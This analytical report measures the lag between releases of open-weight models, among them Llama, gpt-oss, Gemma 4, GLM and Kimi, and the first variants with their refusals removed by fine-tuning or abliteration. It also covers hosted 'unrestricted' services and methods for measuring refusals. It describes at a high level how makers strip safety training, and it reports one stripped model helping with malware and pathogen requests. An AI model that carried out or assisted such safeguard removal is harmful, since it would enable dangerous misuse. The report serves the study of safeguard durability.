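Google probably released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026. Featherless' *gemma-4-31b-it-heretic-ara* (2026) lists an abliterated copy of the 31B chat model with the same date. Its maker used a customised version of Heretic. A second maker's copy followed a day later, according to Featherless' *gemma-4-31B-it-uncensored-heretic* (2026). The same maker's copy of a smaller Gemma 4 model is dated 7 April in Featherless' *gemma-4-26B-A4B-it-uncensored-heretic* (2026). A lag measured for the whole Gemma 4 family ends when someone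 first abliterates any model in it.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told the Financial Times that he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release. The Irish Times reprinted the article as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The figure covers only the removal, so it doesn't establish when he or anyone else uploaded the result. It is also self-reported, and the article doesn't identify which Gemma 4 model he meant. The claim is still plausible, because Weidmann had the program ready and knew it better than anyone, and another person's Heretic variant has the same date as the probable release.

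Qwen3.8-27B has the weakest records of the eight. The fullest timeline is in a blog post by EnGenious, *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026). EnGenious sells AI audits, so it has a commercial interest in guardrails looking fragile. Its timeline dates the release to 15:00 UTC on 14 August and the first abliterated upload to 15 August, but elsewhere the post says the guardrails were removed two days after release. The 15 August date is more likely to be correct, because EnGenious also reports that the uploader's own safety evaluation is dated 15 August.

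We know the hour of the model's release, so if the upload date is in UTC, the variant appeared between 9 and 33 hours later. Featherless' *Huihui-Qwen3.8-27B-abliterated* (2026) dates huihui-ai's version to 16 August, which is between 33 and 57 hours after the model's release.

The variant dated 12 August now looks even more like an empty page created in advance, because that date is at least 39 hours before the release. Alibaba had announced the model on 3 August and promised the weights soon, so variant makers had eleven days to prepare.

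### The eight cases together

The table gives the first stripped variant found for each model, whatever its route.

| Model | Weights public | First variant found | Route | Lag | Quality of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 30 March 2023 | 14 April 2023 | Fine-tune, apparently of the base model | At most 15 days | Hub commit for the variant; announcement date for the release |
| WizardLM-7B | 25 or 26 April 2023 | 4 May 2023 | Fine-tune of the base model | 8 or 9 days | Hub commits; release date approximate |
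| Llama 2 7B | 18 July 2023 | 19 July 2023 | Fine-tune, starting point unclear | 1 day | Good: catalogue date and a quantised copy agree |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 April 2024 | 23 April 2024 | Altered chat model, probably by fine-tuning | 5 days | Good: catalogue date and hub commits agree |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 July 2024 | 24 July 2024 | Abliterated chat model | 1 day | Catalogue date only |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | Abliterated chat model | Probably 1 day, at most 29 | Creation date only |
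| Gemma 4 31B | Probably 2 April 2026 | 2 April 2026 | Abliterated chat model | Probably 0 days | Catalogue date only; release date unconfirmed |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | 15 August 2026 | Abliterated chat model | 1 day | Weak: a company's blog, and an unexplained earlier repository |

The median lag across all routes fell from 9 days for the three models of 2023 to 3 days for the two of 2024 and 1 day for the three of 2025 and 2026. This takes WizardLM's lag as 9 days.

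Nearly all of that decline had happened by July 2023. From Llama 2 onwards, the lags were 1, 5, 1, 1, 0 and 1 days, with the five-day lag belonging to Llama 3. The answer over all routes therefore depends on whether the comparison should include Vicuna and WizardLM.

These two models are worth including because the question covers the time since 2023, and people wanted versions of them without refusals that spring. They also show how long the wait was when makers still had to assemble the data. The spread of a method is one of the things that could shorten the lag, so it makes sense to keep slow cases from before the method was familiar. There is still a case for leaving the two out, because both were small projects that had picked up their refusals from ChatGPT's text, and their developers had not set out to build lasting safeguards.

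The early decline could be luck. If we shuffled the eight lags at random, the two longest would take the first two places once in 28 tries, but that calculation treats Vicuna and WizardLM as independent. They came out within a month of each other, used the same base model and inherited their refusals from the same source. If we count them as one case, seven lags remain, and the longest would come first by luck one time in seven.

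### Altered chat models only

The lag for altered chat models is harder to trace back to 2023. The Vicuna and WizardLM variants seem to have started from LLaMA, a base model, and georgesung's Llama 2 variant probably started from a base model too. Only Luna might have been an altered chat model.

Once a stripped model built on Llama 2's base version was available, people had less reason to work on the chat version, so the missing cases do not mean that Llama 2's safety training was hard to remove. Statisticians would call the base-model variant a competing risk, an event that makes another less likely or prevents us from seeing it. Because that variant appeared within two days, we can infer little about how long it would have taken to strip the chat model.

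The next table separates the routes. Its last column counts only abliterated copies, because that is where the steepest fall appears.

| Model | All routes | Altered chat models | Abliterated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | At most 15 days | None found | Method not yet public |
| WizardLM-7B | 8 or 9 days | None found | Method not yet public |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 day | 1 day if Luna counts, otherwise unknown | Method not yet public |
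| Llama 3 8B | 5 days | 5 days | 13 days or less |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |

From Llama 2 onwards, refusal-free variants of base models appeared about as quickly as they could, though this was not yet true in spring 2023. For altered chat models, the lag fell from five days to about one, counting the fine-tuned variant of Llama 3 that Orenguteng published two weeks before failspy's abliterated copy. If Luna was an altered chat model, there was no such decline, because the earliest lag was already one day. The lag fell from weeks to hours only for abliterated models, starting with failspy's copy at 19 days.

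The fall from five days to one also depends on a single slow model. If five lags were in random order, the longest would have a one-in-five chance of coming first. The drop was complete by July 2024. Heretic came out in late 2025, more than a year after mlabonne's copy of Llama 3.1, so it cannot have caused the drop for models of this size.

The dates suggest that a new method is slow at first and soon gets faster. Hartford's WizardLM variant took more than a week in spring 2023, and by July other makers needed a day or two for Llama 2. Abliteration took up to 13 days to reach Llama 3 in spring 2024, and by July mlabonne needed a day for Llama 3.1. Both times, the lag shrank to about a day within three months. Neither change required weaker safety training from Meta, since people had acquired cleaned data and a recipe in 2023 and a published technique in 2024.

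### How low the lag can go

The lag can't be less than zero, since nobody outside can alter a model before its release, and in practice it must be longer because someone has to download the files, do the work and upload the result. Training alone took georgesung 19 hours on one card, so even a maker who started the minute Llama 2 appeared could not have finished with the same method and card until the following day. The actual upload came two days after release, which left little room for a shorter lag when fine-tuning on one card.

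Abliteration reduced the minimum time because it needs no such training run. If Weidmann's account is right, he needed at most 90 minutes for Gemma 4, while georgesung needed at least 19 hours, nearly thirteen times as long. The gap was larger than these figures suggest, because the 19 hours cover only training, while the 90 minutes cover everything from the model's release to the finished removal.

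Upload dates could easily hide a change of this size. A model released in the morning has a lag of zero days if its refusals are removed in 90 minutes, and one day if the work takes 19 hours. That twelvefold or thirteenfold difference in working time changes the recorded lag by only one day, and could leave it unchanged if the faster job ran past midnight. The lags have stayed at zero or one day since Llama 2, which is consistent with no change in working time but also with a fall from almost two days to an hour or two.

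To find out which, we would need the hour of each release and of each first commit with weights. Hugging Face stores commit times to the second, so we can look them up for surviving repositories, but the developer's release time must also be on record. Of the eight models, only Qwen3.8-27B has a reported hour of release, and its interval of 9 to 33 hours overlaps almost entirely with the possible range for Luna in 2023.

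An extra 17 hours would hardly help defenders patch their software, but the difference between an afternoon and a weekend could matter considerably to a hub deciding how quickly its moderators would have to act.

### What could change the picture

The most likely errors would make the decline look steeper than it was, because finding an earlier variant could shorten the older lags much more than the recent ones. For example, if someone uploaded a refusal-free Llama 3 on 20 April 2024 and later deleted it, the true lag would be two days instead of five, and the decline for altered chat models would nearly disappear. The lag for Gemma 4 is already zero, so a missed upload could not shorten it.

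Creation dates can make a lag look too short, which would have the same effect on the trend. The lags for Llama 3.1, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 probably all depend on creation dates, while quantised copies or commit histories support those for Llama 2 and Llama 3. If the gpt-oss-20b weights arrived on the last possible day, their lag would be 29 days, the longest of the eight, and the lags would no longer show a steady decline. That is unlikely, for the reasons already given.

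The choice of models is a bigger problem. These are famous releases from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, plus two popular research projects, so people who make refusal-free variants have good reason to work on them quickly. Quick removals also attract attention. EnGenious wrote about Qwen3.8-27B because it lost its refusals over a weekend, and Weidmann presumably mentioned Gemma 4 because 90 minutes is impressive. A model that went six weeks without a stripped variant is unlikely to get a blog post. If such coverage has grown since 2023, the recent cases will be more biased toward fast removals than the older ones.

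EnGenious also claims that an abliterated version of a strong open-weight model usually appears within a week, but its post gives no count to support this. All six models from Llama 2 onwards had a stripped variant within five days, but six famous models are not enough to show what is usual among the hundreds that developers publish. A variant of an obscure model could take months to appear, or never appear because nobody wants one.

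The same few cases are much stronger evidence about what was possible. One well-dated example is enough to show that someone could publish a stripped variant of a leading small model within about a day or two in 2023, and Llama 2 provides two. Llama 3.1 provides one for 2024, if its catalogue date is right, and gpt-oss-20b probably provides one for 2025. The 2026 records, for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8-27B, are weaker but suggest the same. So a developer who released a popular small model in the summer of 2023 already had no good reason to expect that a refusal-free variant would take even a week to appear.

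Calculating an average lag for each year would need a sample drawn from a full list of releases, and this sample has gaps. It has no cases between July 2024 and August 2025, when Google released Gemma 3 and Alibaba released Qwen3, and none after August 2026. A slow case in either gap would matter more than another fast one, because the lag is already a day or less and more fast cases would hardly change the trend.

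## Very large models and unusual designs

A hobbyist can load gpt-oss-20b on a single graphics card. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many, and is too large for any ordinary home computer. If short lags between a release and its first refusal-free variant depend on having many hobbyists, the lags should be longer for models this large.

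The memory that a model's weights take up is easy to work out:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 GB, GLM-5.3 takes up 640 GB and Kimi K3 would take up 5,600 GB. An H100, a common data-centre card, holds 80 GB, so the weights alone would fill eight cards for GLM-5.3 and 70 for Kimi K3, leaving no room for computation. Moonshot released K3 in a 4-bit format, which reduces the number of cards needed to hold its weights from 70 to 18.

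Makers can rent this hardware by the hour from cloud companies. Blackfrost, which publishes stripped variants of very large models, reports editing the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 on one machine with eight of the newer B200 cards. To edit a model this large, people must be able to pay for such a machine and know how to use it, but they need it only briefly.

### Dates for the largest models

The table gives the earliest dated evidence of a stripped variant for each model, as of 5 December 2026.

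| Model | Weights public | Earliest evidence of a variant | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | Undated | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-R1 (full model) | 20 January 2025 | Undated | Unknown |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | About December 2025, for the September update | At most about 5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | Late January 2026 | 27 February 2026 | At most about a month |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 21 June 2026 | At most 5 days |
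| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 29 July 2026 | At most 2 days |
| GLM-5.3 | Probably 28 August 2026 | 29 August 2026 | Probably 0 or 1 day |
| Mistral Large 4 | Late October 2026 | None found | More than about 5 weeks (right-censored) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 11 November 2026 | At most 7 days |
| Amazon's Ergo | 1 December 2026 | None found | More than 4 days (right-censored) |

Most of these lags are upper limits, because they are based on the date a web index captured a page or somebody last changed one. The limits fall from months to days down the table, but that could easily be because the later models have better records. We also have no baseline for 2023, when developers released few if any open-weight chat models this large. The table can therefore show that quick removal was possible in 2026, but not that it became quicker.

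Kimi K3 is the hardest test. Within two days of Moonshot publishing the weights, a web index had captured the page for Blackfrost AI's *KIMI-K3-MXFP4-DERISKED*. The name contains none of the usual words, such as "uncensored", "abliterated" or "heretic", but a sister account, Blackfrost Research, describes the group's Kimi K3 derivatives as abliterated. A search for those words would have missed this page and found Uniboshi's *Kimi K3 Abliterated V1*, which was online by 2 August. The upper limit on the delay would then have been six days instead of two.

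The page could have gone up before the weights were complete. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 is about 1,400 GB, which takes about three hours to transfer at one gigabit per second and 31 hours at 100 megabits per second. A maker has to download the model and then upload the result, which is easy to do within two days from a data centre but barely possible over a typical home connection. The date is therefore believable only if the maker worked on rented machines, as Blackfrost did for GLM-5.2.

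It is also unclear how well these early copies work. Uniboshi publishes figures for how much the edit changed the weights, but not for how often the model still refuses. SHS-Lab gives identical figures for its *Kimi K3 Abliterated* and acknowledges that nobody has independently evaluated it. The match suggests that SHS-Lab copied Uniboshi's weights, or at least its description, so it would be unsafe to count the two as separate makers.

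AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) dates the announcement of the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to 24 October. The weights followed on 4 November, according to *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026), a post on an AI-written blog. By 11 November, Stokel-Walker had found a maker advertising an "unrestricted" version. If the maker's page held working weights, the lag was at most a week. Moonshot told reporters that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Removing refusals would not restore an ability the model lacks, so a stripped K3.1 Pro might answer every hacking request and still be less useful to an attacker than its refusal rate suggests.

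GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A variant with refusals removed, *GLM 5.2 Ablated 4L*, was online by 21 June. The variant's maker lists it at 357 billion parameters, less than half of Blackfrost's figure, so part of the description may be left over from an older model.

The dates for earlier Kimi models are less precise. The maker huihui-ai last changed its *kimi-k2-abliterated*, a variant of the September 2025 update to Kimi K2, in about December 2025, but the variant could have been available since September. Huihui-ai's variant of Kimi K2.5 existed by 27 February 2026, about a month after the model's release, because a user called bakosh had a compressed copy of it by then.

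At least one other person tried to remove refusals from K2.5 and failed. In *Kimi-K2.5 Abliteration Research*, hamsaOmar reports that an edit that had worked on K2 did not work on K2.5. The repository has "abliterated" in its name but contains no model weights. A search by name would have counted it as a refusal-free variant, and if it was the earliest result, the measured lag would have been too short.

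### Undated models and political censorship

The lags for Llama 3.1 405B and the full DeepSeek-R1 are unknown because the date of each model's first refusal-free variant is not established. They are not right-censored, which would require a search that found no variants. The closest evidence for R1 is huihui-ai's *DeepSeek-V3-abliterated*, an undated variant of a model with the same design and size. DeepSeek also published several much smaller models under the R1 name, but a refusal-free variant of one of those would not show how long the full model took.

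R1 1776, a well-known variant of R1, could easily get into a table like this by mistake. The AI search company Perplexity published it in February 2025, after retraining R1 to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity was trying to change only the political answers, so although people often call the model uncensored, it may discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and still refuse to write malware. Counting it would give the full R1 a lag of 29 days for a change that has little to do with harmful requests. Conversely, a model stripped of its refusals may still be politically censored, because it may recite the official position where it once declined to answer.

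Mistral Large 4 and Ergo are right-censored, meaning that no variant of either had been found by 5 December. Ergo had been out for only four days, so the absence of a variant means very little. For Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, five weeks without a variant would be far longer than the wait for Kimi K3, which is nearly three times as large. I suspect a variant exists under an unexpected name, as happened with Kimi K3, but low demand could also explain the gap.

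### GLM-5.3 and the hosted service

Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights began on 14 August 2026, when Axios reported the announcement, which puts the release on about 28 August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model has 320 billion parameters and carries the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in use.

The page for dealignai's *GLM-5.3-ABLITERATED-NVFP4* (2026) has a note dating an update to 29 August, so the page existed by then and the lag was probably no more than a day. The maker typed that date by hand, which makes it weaker evidence than a commit. The lag may have been even shorter for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. On the page for *GLM-5.3-Flash-UNCENSORED-FP8* (2026), dealignai asks users to download the files again because of a fix on 28 August. If Z.ai released both models together, dealignai had already uploaded and repaired a stripped GLM-5.3-Flash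 on release day. If the Flash weights came out earlier, the note is much weaker evidence of a short lag.

On 31 August, probably three days after the weights were released, a startup called Abliteration began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. According to Gizmodo, the company was founded in 2025, is based in Palo Alto and advertises AI that "doesn't say no". SC Media reports that customers can use the model through a web browser or an API. On its site, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the company offers the model to customers including security testers and government contractors. A co-founder defended the service by saying that defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible".

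Counting from Z.ai's announcement would give 17 days instead of three. The launch date does not show how long Abliteration took to remove the model's refusals. By 29 August, other people had posted weights with the refusals removed, so the company could have launched with an existing copy, although it says it did the work itself.

The service appears to have worked. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, reports that TechCrunch got it to comply with requests for password-stealing code and for help growing a dangerous pathogen. On 23 October, the company added a second model, based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. If the number in that name is a release date of 17 October, the company launched its version six days after the base model's release.

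### Whether a service counts

This report has so far defined a stripped variant as a published derivative. Nobody outside Abliteration can download the hosted model's weights, so it does not end the first-upload lag. This does not change the figure for GLM-5.3, because downloadable variants came first, but it would matter for a model that only companies had stripped.

Hosted models are worth keeping separate from downloadable ones because a company can change or shut down a hosted model for all its users at once. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October Hugging Face removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. The removal did not affect copies people had already saved. A host can also keep some limits in place. SUN MEDIA's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「說不說」模型* (2026) reports that Abliteration's models still will not produce child sexual abuse material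 or text about self-harm.

For most people, however, the launch of the hosted service matters more than the upload. Few of them can run a 320-billion-parameter model, but anyone with a browser can use a website. If the lag is meant to show when people without special skills or hardware could get answers that the chat model refuses, the service's launch on 31 August is a better date for GLM-5.3 than the upload on or before the 29th. It makes sense to record a separate hosted-service lag, which was about three days for GLM-5.3. The distinction hardly matters for small models, since people can already run the uploaded model at home.

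### Memory, experts and number formats

The most obvious reason to expect longer lags is that very large models need more memory, so fewer people can try to strip them. The lag ends when the first maker finishes, so with a tenth as many makers, the expected wait would be about ten times as long. That could still be short. If a small model would take two hours, a large one would take 20, and the recorded lag might change from zero days to one. The best-dated large models did have short lags, at most five days for GLM-5.2, two for Kimi K3 and probably one for GLM-5.3, compared with zero or one for the small models of 2025 and 2026. Size therefore added a few days at most.

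Most of these models also have a mixture-of-experts design. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, so only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at once. This saves computation but not memory, since the machine normally has to keep all the experts loaded. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 all have this design, and each had a refusal-free variant within five days of release. These dates give little support to the idea that the design slows the removal of refusals, though it could do so if refusal depends on many experts or if older tools expect a model without them.

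Developers increasingly release weights in compressed number formats, which can add a step for anyone who wants to edit them. Lancaster (2026), in *KIMI-2.7-CODE-BF16-DERISKED*, describes expanding a Kimi model from 4 bits per parameter to 16 before editing it, which produced files of about 1.9 terabytes, roughly four times the compressed size. Sometimes other people have already done this step. huihui-ai built both its Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-20b variants on uncompressed copies that Unsloth had posted, so the format added little or no time to that work. *GLM-5 744B Abliterated (FP8)*, a variant in a compressed 8-bit format, does not work, by its uploader's own account, although the format may not be the cause.

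New kinds of layers cause a different delay, because common software cannot run them until somebody adds support. Blackfrost Research warns that its quantised copies of Kimi K3 will not load in the standard version of llama.cpp, a program widely used to run models at home. dealignai's GLM-5.3 variant needs a recent version of a supporting library. Both makers uploaded their models anyway, so unsupported layers seem to lengthen the wide-use lag rather than the first-upload lag.

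gpt-oss-20b helps to separate size from design. It is a mixture-of-experts model that OpenAI released in a 4-bit format, yet its lag was probably one day. Those two features therefore need not cause a long wait when the model fits on one card. If very large models do take longer, their size is the likelier reason. This is only one case, however, and the large models of 2026 leave little delay to explain. Llama 3.1 405B would be a better test because it is very large but has no experts, and Meta released it at 16 bits as well as in a compressed version. A date for its first variant would show the effect of memory almost by itself.

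A model's size may matter more for how many people use a variant than for how soon it appears. On Ollama, huihui-ai's *gpt-oss-abliterated*, which covers both the 20B and 120B models, has about 139,400 downloads, while the same maker's Kimi K2 variant has 689. The original models also differ in popularity, so memory requirements cannot explain all of this two-hundredfold gap.

### Size as a logistics barrier

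Adam Hadley, who runs the counterterrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, argued in the summer of 2026 that a model's size offers less protection than it seems to. He accepts that an individual cannot run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model at home, and that removing refusals gets harder as models grow. But he calls this a logistics barrier, not a safety property, because it disappears as soon as somebody with enough hardware serves a model without refusals to everyone else. He imagined such a service operating from a permissive jurisdiction.

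GLM-5.3 supports his claim, although the jurisdiction was California. By October, AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* was advertising GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed from several providers, so access no longer depended on one company. The evidence for Kimi K3 is less complete. Variant makers have uploaded altered weights, but no public service offering them is as well documented, and Kimi K3 costs more to host because it is nearly nine times the size of GLM-5.3.

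Even so, a logistics barrier can be useful. Someone who runs a small stripped model on a laptop is almost impossible to find, but a company that rents out a very large one can be traced through its customers, bills and address. Hadley himself wants hosting companies to check customers who run stripped models at scale. These checks would not stop a state or a well-funded criminal group with its own machines, but they could cover most other people who want a stripped model too large to run at home.

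## When a variant works and when it is widely used

The lags given so far end when somebody uploads a model and calls it refusal-free. That model may still refuse much of what the original refused, and few people may download it. For Llama 3, the best-known refusal-free variant appeared two weeks after the first. To find out how long people waited for a usable variant, we need the working lag and the wide-use lag.

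### Tests of published variants

Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* contains the broadest test so far. By September 2025, Sokhansanj had collected records of 8,608 repositories from 1,303 Hugging Face accounts. Testing them all would have cost too much, so the study covers 20 altered models and five unaltered ones for comparison. Each model received 50 unsafe requests. Sokhansanj avoided the well-known public test sets because makers may have used them to build their variants.

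In the journal version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, published in October 2025, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The preprint, posted a month earlier, gives 74.1% and 18.8%. In both versions, the altered models complied about four times as often.

Most of these variants clearly complied with more requests, but the increase varied considerably by type of request. For harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. It rose least for requests to write biased or discriminatory text. A variant could therefore pass one test and fail another with a different mix of requests.

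How often the original model refused also matters. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output complied with 39% of the requests before any alteration. Someone could re-upload it unchanged under the name "uncensored", and a casual tester might believe the label.

We can't tell from the study whether first uploads work. Sokhansanj's selection script favoured large and recent models within each family, and none of the 20 is the first known variant of any model dated above. A maker who uploads on release day has less time to check the result than one who uploads a month later, so first variants could well be worse than the 20 in the study.

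### Labels and makers' own tests

Anyone can put "uncensored" in a model's name without testing it. Orenguteng, who fine-tuned Llama 3.1 within three days of its release, later published a second version that also had "Uncensored" in its name. A Hugging Face discussion about the second version is titled "There are still refusal behaviors". One complaint doesn't prove much, but *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) reports that eight different models altered with Heretic still refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful requests. A maker could have published all eight under the same "heretic" label.

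Some makers publish a refusal rate, which is more informative than a label alone. But the maker chooses the requests and the scoring, and can keep a bad result private. The rate is also less precise when the maker tests fewer requests. The uploader of one altered GLM-5.3 claimed a refusal rate of 7.5%, which could mean 3 refusals in 40 requests or 15 in 200. The 95% confidence interval would be about 3% to 20% in the first case and about 5% to 12% in the second.

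Automated tools search for an edit that produces few refusals on a particular set of requests. If the maker then reports the score on that same set, the model will probably look more compliant than it would on new requests. Young (2026) avoided this in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* by scoring edited models on 972 harmful requests not used in the search.

### Counting phrases and judging answers

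*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three ways to detect a refusal. The one that takes the least compute is to search the answer for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". A tester can also use a small classifier trained to recognise refusals, or ask a language model to judge whether the answer is a refusal.

Phrase counting can miss refusals and also record false ones. A model that changes the subject or offers vague generalities has refused in effect, but it may use none of the listed phrases. If a model apologizes and then gives full instructions, a phrase counter will record a refusal. Some tools search only the beginning of the answer, so they also miss a model that starts to comply and then stops.

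Young expected phrase counts to miss refusals that an automatic judge would catch. On average they did not, but for individual models the two methods differed by a mean of 7 percentage points, in either direction. These errors cancel out over dozens of models, but a phrase count can still be wrong about whether one particular upload worked.

The gap can be much larger. Young cites a comparison by a Heretic user in which phrase counting found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while a language-model judge found more than 33. That report is informal, and in earlier work on six unmodified models the two methods never differed by more than 5.5 points. Young suggests that large gaps may arise only in altered models, which are the ones a tester of stripped variants needs to measure accurately. If "working" means refusing fewer than 10% of requests, the Heretic user's model passes by phrase counting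 and fails badly by the language-model judge. Depending on the method, the working lag would then end with that upload or continue until a better variant appeared.

Judges also disagree with each other. Sokhansanj marked 300 answers by hand and compared those marks with the marks of several language models. In 99.7% of cases, GPT-5 agreed with Sokhansanj about whether the tested model had complied, but Llama 3.3 70B agreed in only 68.3%. Sokhansanj was the only human marker, so even the GPT-5 figure shows only agreement with one person's reading of the rules.

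A model can also stop refusing without becoming useful. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, warns that abliterating the largest models is uncertain and often degrades them. In one experiment that Young cites, an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

A severely damaged model produces gibberish. Sokhansanj counts gibberish as a failure to comply, while Young counts it as "not refused" in a breakdown of outcomes. A model that produced only gibberish would therefore score 0% for compliance in Sokhansanj's study and 0% for refusal in Young's, and only Young's result would make the variant look successful. Gibberish made up only 2.6% of responses from Sokhansanj's 20 variants, but it may be more common in rushed uploads.

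### Dating the first variant that works

A fair test has to allow for how much the original model refused. Young uses a measure that does this:

retained refusal = requests that both the original and the variant refuse ÷ requests that the original refuses

If the original refuses 80 of 100 requests and the variant still refuses 20 of those 80, the retained refusal is 25%. Requests that the original already answered don't count, so an unchanged copy of a permissive model scores 100% and fails.

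A variant could reasonably be said to work if its retained refusal is below 20%, according to a judge that reads whole answers, and it still performs about as well as the original on ordinary tasks. The 20% cut-off is arbitrary. For measuring a trend, it matters more that testers use the same cut-off, requests and judge for every year's variants.

Nobody seems to have published such a test for the first variants of the eight small and medium models. Their working lags are at least as long as their first-upload lags, but how much longer is unknown, so working lags could have shrunk or grown since 2023. Someone could still test several early variants, including WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, because their files remain online.

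### What downloads, likes and pulls count

Wide use is harder to date, because the public counters measure requests to a server rather than people. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for certain files, usually a small settings file, so that a model split into many parts counts only once. But it counts each file separately for GGUF, a format popular for running models at home, so a person who copies a whole repository with ten compressed versions adds ten downloads. Someone who downloads a model once and passes it to fifty friends adds only one.

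The download count that Hugging Face normally displays covers only the last 30 days, according to the forum thread *Model download statistics*, so it can fall. The count for a quantised copy of a refusal-free Qwen3.6-27B fell from 88,600 on 12 June 2026 to 85,000 three days later.

Likes are a poor measure of use, because a logged-in user can like a model without having run it. The same quantised copy had 58 likes on 12 June, about one for every 1,500 downloads. In a Hugging Face listing three days later, an unrelated model had 609 likes but fewer than half as many downloads as the quantised copy.

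Ollama shows the total pulls (downloads) for each model, but does not seem to explain how it treats repeat pulls by the same person. Older models have also had more time to accumulate pulls. On 9 May 2026, Ollama showed 114.1 million pulls for Llama 3.1 and 85 million for DeepSeek-R1, but Llama 3.1 had been out for 655 days and R1 for 474. If Ollama listed both soon after release, R1 had averaged slightly more pulls a day (about 179,000 against 174,000).

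A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of download histories on Hugging Face, attributes many downloads of models from before 2023 to outdated software that keeps fetching them automatically. To limit this effect, the study counts only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

### The Llama 2 and gpt-oss variants on Ollama

Age matters when comparing the two stripped variants with the clearest pull counts. Ollama showed 2.6 million pulls for the uncensored Llama 2 on 4 June 2026 and 139,400 for huihui-ai's abliterated gpt-oss on 14 June. The older Llama 2 variant had almost 19 times as many pulls.

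The Llama 2 variant had been on Hugging Face for about 1,050 days and the gpt-oss variant for about 312. The Llama 2 variant therefore averaged roughly 2,500 Ollama pulls a day and the gpt-oss variant roughly 450, so adjusting for age cuts the ratio from 19 to between 5 and 6. The real ratio may be a little different, because either variant may have reached Ollama after its first day on Hugging Face.

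Placement probably explains some of what remains. The Llama 2 variant is in Ollama's main library under a short name, while the gpt-oss variant is under huihui-ai's own account, where fewer people will come across it. There were also fewer refusal-free models to choose from in 2023. huihui-ai also does little to promote the gpt-oss variant, which it calls a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation".

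None of this shows how long after either model's release its variant became widely used. We can't tell from a total read in June 2026 whether the Llama 2 variant passed 10,000 pulls in its first week or its first year.

### A threshold for wide use

A threshold for wide use must count downloads over the same length of time for old and new variants. One option is to date wide use from the first day on which any one of a model's stripped variants, counted together with its quantised copies, has had 10,000 downloads in the previous 30 days. If no variant has reached that number, the wide-use lag is right-censored.

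A threshold of 10,000 downloads excludes most uploads. The repositories with download data in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* averaged about 5,500 lifetime downloads, and most had far fewer, because 20 accounts received 85.8% of the total. Popular variants can still pass the threshold easily. The Qwen3.6-27B copy, for example, had 85,000 monthly downloads.

Qwen3.8-27B is a closer case. One stripped variant reportedly had 4,285 downloads within days of its upload, but accounts differ on how many days. At a constant pace, it would have reached 10,000 downloads in about a week if the first 4,285 took three days, or in more than two weeks if they took seven. This disagreement affects the estimated lag to wide use more than the uncertainty over whether the variant was uploaded one or two days after the model's release.

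As more people use Hugging Face, any variant will reach a fixed threshold of 10,000 downloads sooner, even if stripped models are no more popular relative to others. A second version of the lag should therefore use a relative threshold, such as 1% of the original chat model's downloads over the same 30 days. If only the fixed-threshold lag has shrunk, the growth of the site is the likely reason.

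Applying either threshold to past releases requires old download figures, which Hugging Face does not show to the public. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, owners can export daily records of their own repositories and pay for more detailed logs. Everyone else needs figures that were saved at the time. Subtracting one all-time total from another is also unreliable. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user reported that the all-time totals of three popular models had fallen by 3.6% to 10.4% in five days in June 2026. Hugging Face staff called this a known issue.

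The best historical source is *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which uses Hugging Face's internal databases to compile weekly downloads from June 2020 onwards. The later version extends the series to August 2025 and announces the release of the data. Lambert and Brand's daily scans, which began in July 2025, can cover the period after that if they kept the download figures.

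| Stripped variants of | First 30 days fall in | Source that could supply downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, WizardLM-7B, Llama 2 | April to August 2023 | Weekly history |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | April to August 2024 | Weekly history |
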